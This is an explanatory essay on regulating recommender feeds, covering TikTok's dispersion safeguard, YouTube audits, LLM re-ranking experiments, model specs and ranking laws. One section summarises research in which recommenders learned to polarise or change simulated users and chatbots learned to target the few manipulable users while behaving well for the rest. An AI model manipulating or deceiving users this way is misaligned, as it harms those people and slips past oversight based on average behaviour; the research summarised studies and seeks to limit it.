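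Kaplan and colleagues published a test that anyone can examine, and it only partly supports the Commission. They copied a TikTok account that had watched cooking videos, so every copy started with the same history, then had the copies behave differently over the next 200 videos.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
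| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts in the last row sent conflicting signals about the same videos, and pressing the button had more effect than watching. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the algorithm puts viewing time first. But the accounts pressed the button on every cooking video they recognised. Few people would do that, because the button is in a menu that TikTok users open with a long press or through the share button. The Commission also said that the button stops working after a while. In addition, the test used videos about cooking, not depression.

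In a longer version of the test, some accounts skipped a subject for 200 videos and then began watching it again. They got significantly more of the subject than copies that kept skipping in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Such increases were rarer after "Not Interested". For most people, a feed should respond this way, because watching cooking videos again suggests a renewed interest in cooking. But if somebody trying to give up gambling lapses and watches betting videos one evening, the feed could start showing them more.

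### Dispersion without a stated limit

TikTok already has a safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion. Its 2025 risk report uses the term "Concentrated Content" for videos that comply with its rules but may become a problem if somebody watches many of them. Dispersion models are designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on such themes. This works like a rule about sequences, which a filter that checks each video separately can't enforce.

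The rule has no published numerical limit, however. Isola notes that the report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Without a published figure, nobody outside TikTok can tell whether the dispersion model is failing or is working as intended but allowing too much repetition. The published summaries of the Commission's finding don't give a number either. According to them, TikTok doesn't reduce similar videos sufficiently, which leaves the company and the Commission to argue over how much reduction would be sufficient.

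Isola's second, more damaging criticism concerns TikTok's evidence that its safeguards work. TikTok rates the risk from "online engagement" as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so the count doesn't show whether dispersion works. In the example above, the platform could remove every video that scored over 0.5, report a perfect removal record, and still show the girl all 120 videos. The right evidence would be the share of users whose feeds exceed a set level of repetition, with and without dispersion.

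TikTok probably has evidence of that kind. According to an internal review that Martin describes and Bloomberg first reported, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group, from which it withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies keep control groups to measure what a change does. Chase Nasca, who was in the group, had been watching a series of videos about sadness and suicide before he killed himself in February 2022, aged 16. His death shows why withholding a safeguard from teenagers is a serious decision, though it doesn't establish that the safeguard would have saved him.

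*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the European risk reports of TikTok and Meta with internal documents from American lawsuits and finds the same gap more generally. The reports list safeguards without measuring their effects, while the documents describe detailed internal tracking. The share of minors who used tools such as break reminders and parental controls was often below 2%. TikTok's leadership also required at first that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%, a precise written rule that protected engagement.

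Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the DSA's weakness is that regulators have to prove a breach without having set clear standards first. She wants binding design standards that companies have to prove they meet. A published cap would make that proof much easier. But regulators would have to set the cap before anyone knew much about how harm grows with repetition, and a platform could treat a cap of 20% as permission to stay at 19%. TikTok may still supply better evidence, since platforms had published only some of their 2026 risk reports by 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

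### How a feed changes the person it learns from

A feed can become repetitive without anyone intending it. Suppose 10% of a user's videos are sad, and he finishes 60% of the sad ones but only 40% of the others. Each night the software sets the next day's share of sad videos equal to their share of the videos he finished. The ratio of sad videos to others then grows by half every day (0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5).

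| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad videos | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% | 36% | 46% | 56% |

His tastes haven't changed during the week. The software has turned a mild preference into most of the feed because it learns from choices that its own earlier selection shaped. A cap of one in five would stop the growth on day 3. Real systems also try new subjects and draw on other users' behaviour, so they needn't behave like this. But the example shows why Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, attributes rabbit holes to users and the algorithm together.

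The loop becomes stronger if watching sad videos makes the user want more of them, because his new behaviour then trains the ranking to show them even more. Three groups of researchers have used simulated users to study a separate question, whether software could learn to cause such changes because they improve its results.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that ordinary training treats users as fixed, so a network trained only to predict the next click is not rewarded for changing the person who clicks. Adding an outer loop that compares several versions of the software and keeps the most successful can create that reward. In their simulated recommender, strong outer loops improved performance partly by changing the users.

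In an invented example, version A of an algorithm gets clicks on 50% of its items. Version B gets clicks on 45%, but people who have used it for a week have a click rate 15 percentage points higher on whatever they see afterwards.

| Version | Week 1 | Week 2, same users | Average | Week 2, users swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| B | 45% | 60% | 52.5% | 45% | 45% |

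A company that compares two-week averages will keep B, although B is worse at choosing items and gets the higher average only by changing people. Swapping the users after a week reverses the result, because B no longer benefits from having changed its users. Krueger and his colleagues proposed a similar remedy, moving the learning programs between groups of users during training, and it removed the problem in their tests. A rule about how long a platform's experiments run and who takes part could therefore affect whether its feed changes its users.

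Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied software that directly maximises engagement over a long period. Their program recommended political posts to simulated users whose opinions shifted with what they saw. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because they then responded more reliably to posts that matched their new views. Every post in such a sequence could obey the rules about content.

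In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested a way to limit such changes. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict, before a new recommender was put into use, how it would change people's preferences. They then penalised the recommender for moving preferences outside a range they defined as safe, such as the range in which preferences would have drifted without it. In simulation, the penalised recommender avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged.

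This is the closest thing in the literature to a cap on influence, but like a cap on repetition, it leaves somebody to decide which changes are safe. No obvious record shows how a teenager's interests would have developed without any feed. Penalizing every change in preference would also be a mistake, because it would penalize a feed for introducing somebody to jazz, and people often value having acquired a new taste.

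In all three studies, the programmers decided how easily the simulated users would change. The results therefore show that software with certain goals will exploit changeable users, but not how changeable real people are. Later work has replaced the simple recommenders with language models, but the users are still simulated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win users' approval. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the rest. A check based on the average user would miss this, as would a cap only on average exposure.

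### The evidence from YouTube

When the Commission opened its case in February 2024, its concerns about rabbit holes included radicalisation, as BetaNews' *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors* (2024) reported. By November 2026, the case centred on mental health because, an official said, the evidence was strongest there. Research on YouTube supports that choice. Ghasemian and colleagues summarise recent audits as finding no extremist rabbit holes and only very mild ideological narrowing.

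The best evidence on cause and effect comes from an experiment by several of the same researchers, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024). They gave each group of automated accounts a real person's viewing history. One account then watched the videos the person had actually watched next, while the others followed a fixed rule, such as always taking the top recommendation. Comparing the accounts separates the effect of the person's choices from that of the algorithm. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history within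 about 30 videos, while the homepage recommendations took longer to change.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combines surveys and browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment accounted for most viewing of extremist channels, and they usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for those channels. The researchers suggest that changes YouTube made in 2019 may explain why, so the results don't rule out that the earlier algorithm recommended extremist channels more often.

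The largest of these audits, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023), used 100,000 automated accounts and found slightly more cause for concern. The recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts kept watching, but a growing share came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. That share never exceeded 2.5%, yet 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation. Small chances add up over a sequence. If each recommendation has a 2.5% chance of being problematic, somebody who sees 20 has a 40% chance of seeing at least one that is.

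These studies measured whether recommendations lead people towards more extreme videos. The Commission's complaint is that TikTok keeps showing the same kind of video, so the studies don't contradict it. A feed can go from 10% sad videos to 60% without any video being sadder than the first. The services also differ. A YouTube viewer often picks from a list of recommendations, whereas TikTok plays the next video and learns from how long the person watches.

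Evidence of repetition on TikTok is easy to find. Dittmer reports that in research by Amnesty International, a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. In the first stage of Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, accounts searched for a subject, watched 25 videos about it, and then watched every video on that subject that the For You feed offered. When the subject was sports betting, 89 of the next 200 videos were about it, compared with three for an account that had shown no interest. Nobody watches quite like that, finishing every video on one subject and skipping the rest, so 89 is probably near the most a real user would see. It is much less certain how many real users come close to that figure and how much it harms them.

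## Rules in plain language, applied by a language model

Filters, weights and caps all require someone to turn a word such as "sadness" or "misleading" into a category or a number. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, let engineers skip that step. An engineer can write the rule in ordinary sentences, add a description of the viewer and a list of candidate items, and instruct the model to reorder the items.

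Such a rule might be "Don't show graphic violence unless the viewer is looking for evidence of a crime." A filter with one setting for violence can't apply this rule, and a weighted score needs a separate weight for every context someone has anticipated. A language model that receives the lawyer's search and a description of the war-crimes video can usually infer that the exception applies. This answers a large part of the particularist objection, because nobody has to list in advance the contexts in which violence counts for or against a video.

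Using a language model to apply a rule doesn't settle whose reading of the rule is right. Open texture is a property of the rule's wording, so even a better reader will meet cases that the drafters never decided. If a militia posts the video to boast, some people would call it evidence and others propaganda. The model will still rank it, and nobody could tell from the list that its classification was open to dispute.

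### The same instructions, three models

Ghasemian and colleagues tested this kind of re-ranking on YouTube's sidebar recommendations. The media company Nielsen had recorded what a panel of Americans watched on desktop computers in 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had then replayed those histories and saved the 30 videos YouTube recommended after each one. From these records, the researchers built 9,848 sessions from 97 people. Each session consists of ten videos a person watched in a row, many of them political, and the 30 recommendations that followed. The sessions overlap heavily, so 97 is a better measure of the sample size than 9,848.

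Three language models re-ranked the candidates: OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, its much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose weights anyone can download. They worked from summaries of up to 150 words, which covered only the first ten to twelve minutes of each video. The average video lasted 31 minutes, so a talk that turned to secret plots halfway through could look harmless.

Each model received two versions of the prompt. The plain version had an instruction to rank the candidates by how well they fitted the person's recent viewing. The longer version added instructions to include a range of political viewpoints, not to promote conspiratorial or extremist videos or well-known misinformation, and to put potentially harmful videos near the end. It didn't define "conspiratorial" or "extremist".

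The main results cover 76 people in right-leaning viewing sessions, because the data held few left-leaning sessions and little problematic material from the left. In the first three columns of figures below, a random order would give 0.5. A figure of 0.24 under "Problematic" means a conspiratorial or extreme video ranks above an ordinary one 24% of the time.

| Ranking | Problematic | Matches the viewer's politics | Resembles the next video watched | Spread of views in the top ten |
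|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.35 |
| Plain prompt, Sol | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Plain prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1.31 |
| Longer prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.56 |
| Longer prompt, Sol | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Longer prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 1.43 |

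A few sentences of instruction had a large effect. Compared with the same model under the plain prompt, the problematic figure fell by 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.26 for Sol and 0.33 for Qwen3.8. Compared with YouTube's order, the standardised effects (the average change divided by how much the change varies between sessions) were −0.24, −0.99 and −0.71 respectively. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Problematic videos made up about 20% of the top five places in YouTube's list, where viewers are most likely to look, with higher places counted more heavily. The plain prompt raised that share to 35% with two of the models, and the longer prompt cut it to 10–15% with all three.

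The instruction to broaden views had less effect. The last column measures how evenly the top ten videos spread across the political spectrum. The longer prompt restored the variety that the plain prompt had removed, but no model's list was measurably more varied than YouTube's. A re-ranker can only rearrange the 30 videos it receives, so a rule about variety might have more effect at the stage where the system picks candidates.

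The rule also made the lists less relevant. The longer prompt lowered resemblance to the next video watched by 0.07 to 0.09, and a separate measure of whether the topics matched by 0.03 to 0.06. Ghasemian and colleagues stress that the constrained lists still did at least as well as YouTube on both measures. That comparison favors the constrained lists, because YouTube doesn't rank by resemblance and scores no better than chance on it. In 106 sessions, the video that the person watched next was among the candidates. YouTube's order scored 0.70 at putting that video above the others, and the longer prompt scored 0.59. Only 18 people supplied those sessions, and YouTube's own placing had probably influenced what they watched, so the gap is uncertain, but it would matter to a platform deciding whether to replace its own order.

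### What the models read into the words

The plain prompt contained no rule about conspiracy theories, yet the models ranked such videos differently. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved them up for people who had watched similar ones, while Sol left them about where YouTube had ranked them. Ghasemian and colleagues suspect that Sol has restrictions of its own. When they used a third prompt to ask openly for videos that matched the viewer's politics, Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. A platform that rents such a model therefore also gets rules written by another company.

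Even "fits the person's recent viewing" needed interpreting, because it didn't specify whether subject or political side mattered more, and the models interpreted it differently depending on the subject. In artificial sessions, the researchers gave the models histories about a single subject from one political extreme. The candidates were either on the same subject from the opposite side or on another subject from the same side. For abortion and immigration, all three models favoured the same subject. For elections, they leaned much more towards the same side and in most cases put it first, although the prompt didn't mention politics. Elections overlap with many other subjects, so the topic was a weaker clue.

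People didn't agree on the words either. The two research assistants whose agreement was only 0.44 labelled 300 videos as problematic or not, and a third person settled their disagreements. The measure behind that figure is called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If each assistant had called 40% of the videos problematic, they would have agreed on 52% by chance (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). A kappa of 0.44 would then mean that they agreed on about 73% and disagreed on about 80 of the 300 videos.

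To count problematic videos in the full data, Ghasemian and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with a different prompt. Judged by the final human labels, it found 88% of the problematic videos (its recall), but only 62% of the videos it flagged were problematic (its precision). They also tested two other models. For every 100 videos that people finally labeled problematic, GPT-4o-mini flagged about 142 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about 78. Each model agreed with the human labels roughly as well as the two assistants had agreed with each other (kappas of 0.41 to 0.44). No model was clearly worse than the others, but a creator with a borderline video would much prefer to have Claude judge it, because it flagged far fewer videos than GPT-4o-mini.

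If these labelling errors are random, they would usually make a real difference in the table look smaller. Shared errors are more worrying. If all language models tend to label the same style of speech as conspiratorial, the re-ranker will demote those videos and the classifier's labels will make that look like a success. The effect is probably too large for shared errors to explain all of it, and it was larger for the two models that didn't do the labelling. A stronger test would have people label the top of each list without knowing which prompt had produced it.

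### Feeds ranked by chosen values

With a whole-list prompt, the model both interprets the words and decides the final order. Researchers have also tried using the model only to interpret the words. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o scored each post on X for each value, from 0 (the value is absent or the post opposes it) to 6 (strongly expressed). The viewer gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software added up the weighted scores, as X's own software does with predicted clicks.

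If somebody gives tradition a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, a post about a village festival that scores 5 for tradition and 2 for achievement gets 4 points. Unlike with a whole-list prompt, anybody with the scores can recalculate the order and find out which judgement put a post where it is. But a weighted sum can't express a condition such as "show me more about public safety, but only in posts about politics", which a prompt could.

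The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and saw two feeds side by side, both drawn from their own For You posts. X's algorithm had ordered one, and the other put posts expressing one of the person's top values first. People correctly identified the feed ordered by that value in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. If those who couldn't tell guessed, people recognised the value in about half the trials. They were right in 90% of trials for caring and 62% for independent action, but did no better than chance for avoiding upsetting others, which Schwartz calls interpersonal conformity.

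In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed a single value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more than one recognised it 61.5% of the time. Under the same assumption about guessing, the second group recognised their settings without guessing in fewer than one in four trials. A rule can work without people noticing it, but viewers who can't tell whether a control has done anything are unlikely to notice when it stops working.

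In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a much longer menu of values. They started with 145 values from six published lists, dropped those that a computer couldn't judge from a single post, and merged those that often appeared in the same posts, which left 78. A browser extension uses GPT-4o-mini to mark each value as absent, weakly present or strongly present in a post, and reorders about 70 posts at a time in five to ten seconds. In a check on 12 of the values, the model's judgment of whether a value was present matched the averaged judgment of five people 81.2% of the time.

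Of the 12 people interviewed, ten preferred the full library to a shorter list, and some described clear changes in their feeds. The study didn't include a blind test like the one above, so the interviews are weaker evidence that the feeds matched what people had asked for. In a larger experiment with 257 people, those choosing from a short list gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07 and seem to have used narrower terms such as "tolerance" and "broadminded" instead. Many people who ask for equality may therefore want something more specific, and a platform offering only the broad word wouldn't find that out.

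Kolluri and colleagues had to leave out "diversity of content" because no single post is diverse. Any method that labels posts one by one has this limit, which is why 120 sad videos can get through a filter. The researchers also left out values that depend heavily on the individual. The remaining labels try to match what people on average see in a post, but an average can hide disagreement. If two people rate a post 6 for tolerance and two rate it 0, a model that answers 3 matches the average but none of the four ratings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores were closer to the average rating than a typical person's were, but they also think differences in how people read posts explain some of the failures of recognition. They suggest building separate classifiers for different groups of users. A platform that did so could apply the same published word differently to different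 people, which may suit a personal setting but would be hard to defend for a ban.

### Conflicts and gaps in written principles

Companies that make language models have had the same difficulties with their own rulebooks, called model specifications, which set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where these documents contradict themselves or fail to cover a case. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two respectable values against each other. In one, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. Twelve leading models answered, and their answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

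The researchers then tested how well five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three language models judged the answers, reading the whole document each time. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested. In cases where the five models had answered alike, all five fell short of the Spec 0.7% of the time, compared with 9.7% where they had disagreed most. When very different answers all fail, the Spec itself may be at fault, and the researchers did find conflicting principles in such cases. They also found the opposite problem, where very different answers all passed because the Spec gave no reason to prefer one.

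The judges disagreed too. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. The 9.7% failure rate is the share of answers that at least two judges objected to. If one objection is enough, the rate for the same answers under the same rules is about five times higher, at 49.4%. The requests were designed to be difficult, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

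A ranking prompt can have the same faults. The longer prompt in the YouTube study asks for diverse viewpoints "whenever possible" near the beginning, but further down asks for them only "among similarly relevant videos". Only the first wording would justify moving a less relevant video up to add variety. The prompt also excludes anything "widely known to contain misinformation" without specifying who has to know it. When each party regards the other's main claim as false, a model may be unable to satisfy both the request for variety and the ban on misinformation.

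Lawyers have long experience with this kind of text, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two of their methods. One adds instructions modelled on the canons of interpretation, the rules of thumb that judges use to read statutes. The other repeatedly rewrites the rules until different readings converge, much as an agency issues regulations to fill in a vague law. Both made interpretation more consistent in early tests.

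The choice of canon could affect how a model applies the YouTube prompt, which tells it to rank "potentially harmful or conspiratorial content" lower. Under one traditional canon, a word takes its meaning from the words around it, so "harmful" would cover political deception but not a dangerous stunt. A judge who reads for purpose might include the stunt, since the aim is to protect viewers. Naming the canon in the prompt would make the choice visible and more likely to be the same each time, but wouldn't make it correct. Canons often support opposite readings, as the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn showed in 1950 by setting them out in opposing pairs. Rewriting the rule to mention stunts is better where somebody has thought of them, but it brings back the growing list of clauses that plain language was supposed to avoid.

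### OpenAI's move from detailed rules to values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The company retired most of its detailed rules on style, since the best way to answer varies with the person, the language and the culture. It kept firm safety boundaries. A revised chain of command sets out which instructions apply when they conflict, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the limits, the businesses that build on its models give directions within them, and users give directions within those.

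One of the new examples in OpenAI's guidance is a small ranking problem. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Few feeds do anything similar. The guidance also lets users ask for a particular political perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. A re-ranker that moves right-leaning election videos up for a right-leaning viewer comes close to making that inference, although OpenAI wrote the guidance for conversations, not feeds.

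The change suggests a smaller role for fixed rules. OpenAI still uses them where a mistake would be serious and it wants the same answer every time, but has dropped many of them where people's tastes differ. A platform could likewise use a fixed filter for illegal material and a language model for requests such as "more long articles, fewer quarrels". Misleading posts fit neither group well. Judging them takes context, which favours a language model, but people whose posts lose their audience want to know the rule in advance, which favours a fixed rule.

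The reorganisation doesn't show that values work better than detailed rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version close to the old one in practice, and complains that many of the added examples have answers that are already obvious for several reasons. Someone writing a ranking rule could easily make the same mistake. A video that calls for murder, denies an election result and sells fake medicine is a poor example of extremism, because it doesn't help a model judge a calm, two-hour interview with a conspiracy theorist.

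### When the model changes and the text doesn't

A platform could publish a plain-language rule in full, and most users could read it, unlike a trained ranking network. But the rule's effect depends on the model that applies it. If a company had used the longer YouTube prompt with GPT-4o-mini and then upgraded to Sol, the chance of a problematic video outranking an ordinary one would have fallen from 43% to 24% with no change to the prompt. Many people would welcome that change, but a creator whose videos lost their audience because of it would find no explanation in the published rule. Another upgrade could raise the figure again.

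Somebody has to edit the code to change the outcome of a filter or a weight, and the edit leaves a record. A platform can get some of the same stability by staying with one version of a language model, but it would also keep that version's mistakes. If it rents the model from another company, it can stay only as long as that company keeps the version available. It could instead test each new version on a saved set of a few thousand difficult cases with agreed answers before switching. People would first have to agree on those answers, and the two research assistants disagreed on roughly a quarter of their videos.

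A new version of a language model may change how the rules are applied in thousands of cases at once, and the company that installs it won't know which ones until it runs the old cases again. An appeal court that changes its reading of a statute, by contrast, publishes a judgment with reasons that lawyers can cite in later cases.

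## Rules and standards in the law on recommender systems

Courts publish reasons partly because legislators leave them so much to interpret. A legislature that wants to control ranking can leave courts less to interpret by writing a rule instead of a standard. In a 1992 article, the American legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two. Setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour takes research and argument, but afterwards a driver or a police officer can apply it by reading a dial. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is quick to write, but drivers have to guess what it means, and each court must decide what was excessive on that road on that day.

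If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard but saves *a* each time somebody applies it, the rule becomes cheaper after *F*/*a* applications. If *F* is €5 million and *a* is €50,000, that takes 100 applications. Kaplow therefore favoured rules for conduct that is common and much the same each time, and standards for conduct that is rare and varied. It is unclear which suits ranking. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) cover only a few dozen services, so regulators bring few cases, which favours standards. But engineers at those companies have to apply the law every time they change a feed, which favours rules.

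Rules also encourage companies to do whatever the wording allows. If a law required a pause after an hour of scrolling, a company could restart the clock whenever the user opened a message. A court applying a standard could treat that as evasion. Kaplow blamed the problem on simple rules, since legislators could write a longer rule that anticipated the evasion. But they would need to know about it beforehand, and companies usually know first.

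The table puts the main laws on ranking roughly in order, from the most rule-like to the least.

| Provision | What the text requires | Who must comply | What proves a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | At least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | No such version exists |
| China, Article 17 (2022) | A convenient way to turn off personalised recommendation | Companies that use recommendation algorithms in mainland China | The control is missing or inconvenient |
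| New York, SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | No feed ranked with data about the user for under-18s, unless a parent consents | Services that have such feeds as a significant part | A child got such a feed without a parent's consent |
| California, SB 976 (2024) | Much the same | Similar services | The same, and until 2027 the company must also have known the user was a child |
| DSA, Article 27 | The main ranking parameters in plain language, and an easily accessible way to switch between options | Online platforms, except those of micro and small firms | The explanation is unclear or incomplete, or the control is hard to reach |
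| UK, Ofcom's children's codes (2025) | Keep the most harmful kinds of content out of children's feeds | Riskier services that children are likely to use | The company neither followed the code nor met the underlying duty in another way |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them | The same services as Article 38 | The assessment missed something important, or the measures fell short |
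| China, Articles 6 and 8 (2022) | Promote mainstream values, and don't lead users into addiction | The same companies as Article 17 | Officials judge that the service fell short |

### Stated aims, codes and definitions

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, include moral aims. Article 6 requires companies to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy", and Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 6 is closer to Kent Anderson's three laws than anything else in the table, and it has the same defect, because no test could show how much positive energy a ranked list contains. The article therefore means whatever officials decide. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads enforcement, also oversees internet censorship in China, and the vague wording lets it tell companies what to promote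 without putting that in a statute.

Other articles are narrower. Users can delete the labels an algorithm has attached to them, and companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms within ten working days of launch. Article 12 encourages companies to spread out similar items in a feed, much as TikTok's dispersion models do, but sets no numerical requirement. Fines under the provisions run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000, so the regulator's other powers are a greater threat to a large company. In November 2024, the authorities began a three-month campaign against feeds that keep repeating the same kind of content, among other abuses. They gave companies a checklist for examining their own algorithms, with some of the detail that the articles lack.

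The United Kingdom combines a standard with an official list of ways to meet it. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to protect children with proportionate measures, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, lists measures in codes of practice. One measure is to keep pornography and content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders out of children's recommendations. A company that follows the code counts as having met the duty. It may take other measures, but must then show that they work. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues DSA Guidance On Protecting Children Online* dates Ofcom's rules to 25 July 2025 and describes them as much more detailed than the EU's equivalent guidance. An older code from the UK's data protection regulator requires services to switch off profiling of children by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. Combining a standard with a list gives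 small companies the certainty of a rule and lets large ones experiment, but a company that has worked through the list has little reason to look for risks that Ofcom missed.

New York and California broadly define an "addictive feed" as one that uses information about a person or their device to select or order other users' posts. The definition excludes search results and chronological feeds of posts from accounts a child has chosen to follow. An engineer can check whether a feed meets the definition by looking at the ranking's inputs, without deciding whether anything is addictive or harmful. But the definition matches the harm only loosely, since it covers a personalised feed of chemistry lessons but not a feed that shows every child the same endless series of popular videos about dieting.

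New York's Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the detailed rules. Her September 2025 draft defined "a significant part" of a service as 20% of users' time. From 1 January 2027, California's statute requires companies to check users' ages. Until then, a company that doesn't know a user is a child may show that user the feed.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Article 27 of the DSA requires a platform to name the criteria that matter most in its ranking and give the reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't require the platform to publish their weights. X could comply with a sentence explaining that a reply counts for more than a like, and why, without disclosing that the weights are 5 and 0.5.

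Article 38 is clearer, but it depends on the meaning of profiling. The DSA takes its definition from EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or location. A list of the most popular posts in Europe clearly complies. A list of posts popular near the user is harder to classify. When Amazon challenged its designation under the DSA, it argued that Article 38 would harm shoppers and small sellers. The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), because shoppers can keep the profiled recommendations, or return to them if they dislike the alternative. Amazon said it would appeal, according to SpaceDaily's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

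A Dutch case showed that the two articles leave more for a judge to decide than they seem to. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over both problems in September 2025. Article 27(3) requires a control that lets users select and modify their preferred option "at any time" and that is "directly and easily accessible" from the place where the ranking happens, but it doesn't specify how long a choice lasts.

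The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October 2025. As *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains, the court reasoned that people choose a feed without profiling deliberately, and that opening another section of the app doesn't deliberately undo that choice. It found that making people choose repeatedly tires them and so impairs their autonomy, which also conflicts with Article 25, the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces. The court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice when they move around the app or close it, and to make the control easy to reach on the pages where it had been hard to find. Meta had two weeks to comply, or it would owe €100,000 a day.

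Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch elections later that month, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that together these arguments would have meant that Meta never had to comply. An interim ruling extended the deadline to 31 December, and Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the judgment. It kept roughly 4% of users on the old version until at least mid-March, citing bugs.

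In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not decide again whether Meta had broken the DSA, because Meta had withdrawn its main objections and reserved them for later proceedings. The court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, partly because Meta would have reached the old maximum so quickly. At €100,000 a day, that would have taken 50 days, and reaching the new maximum takes 100. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so even the higher maximum is less than an hour's revenue.

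Bits of Freedom lost a smaller point that shows how much interpretation an apparently simple rule can need. On the iPhone version of Instagram, users reach the other feeds through a small "v" next to the words "For You". Bits of Freedom argued that people wouldn't recognise this as a menu. Nobody seems to have tested whether users do, but the judges found it plausible that they would, because the symbol commonly marks a drop-down list.

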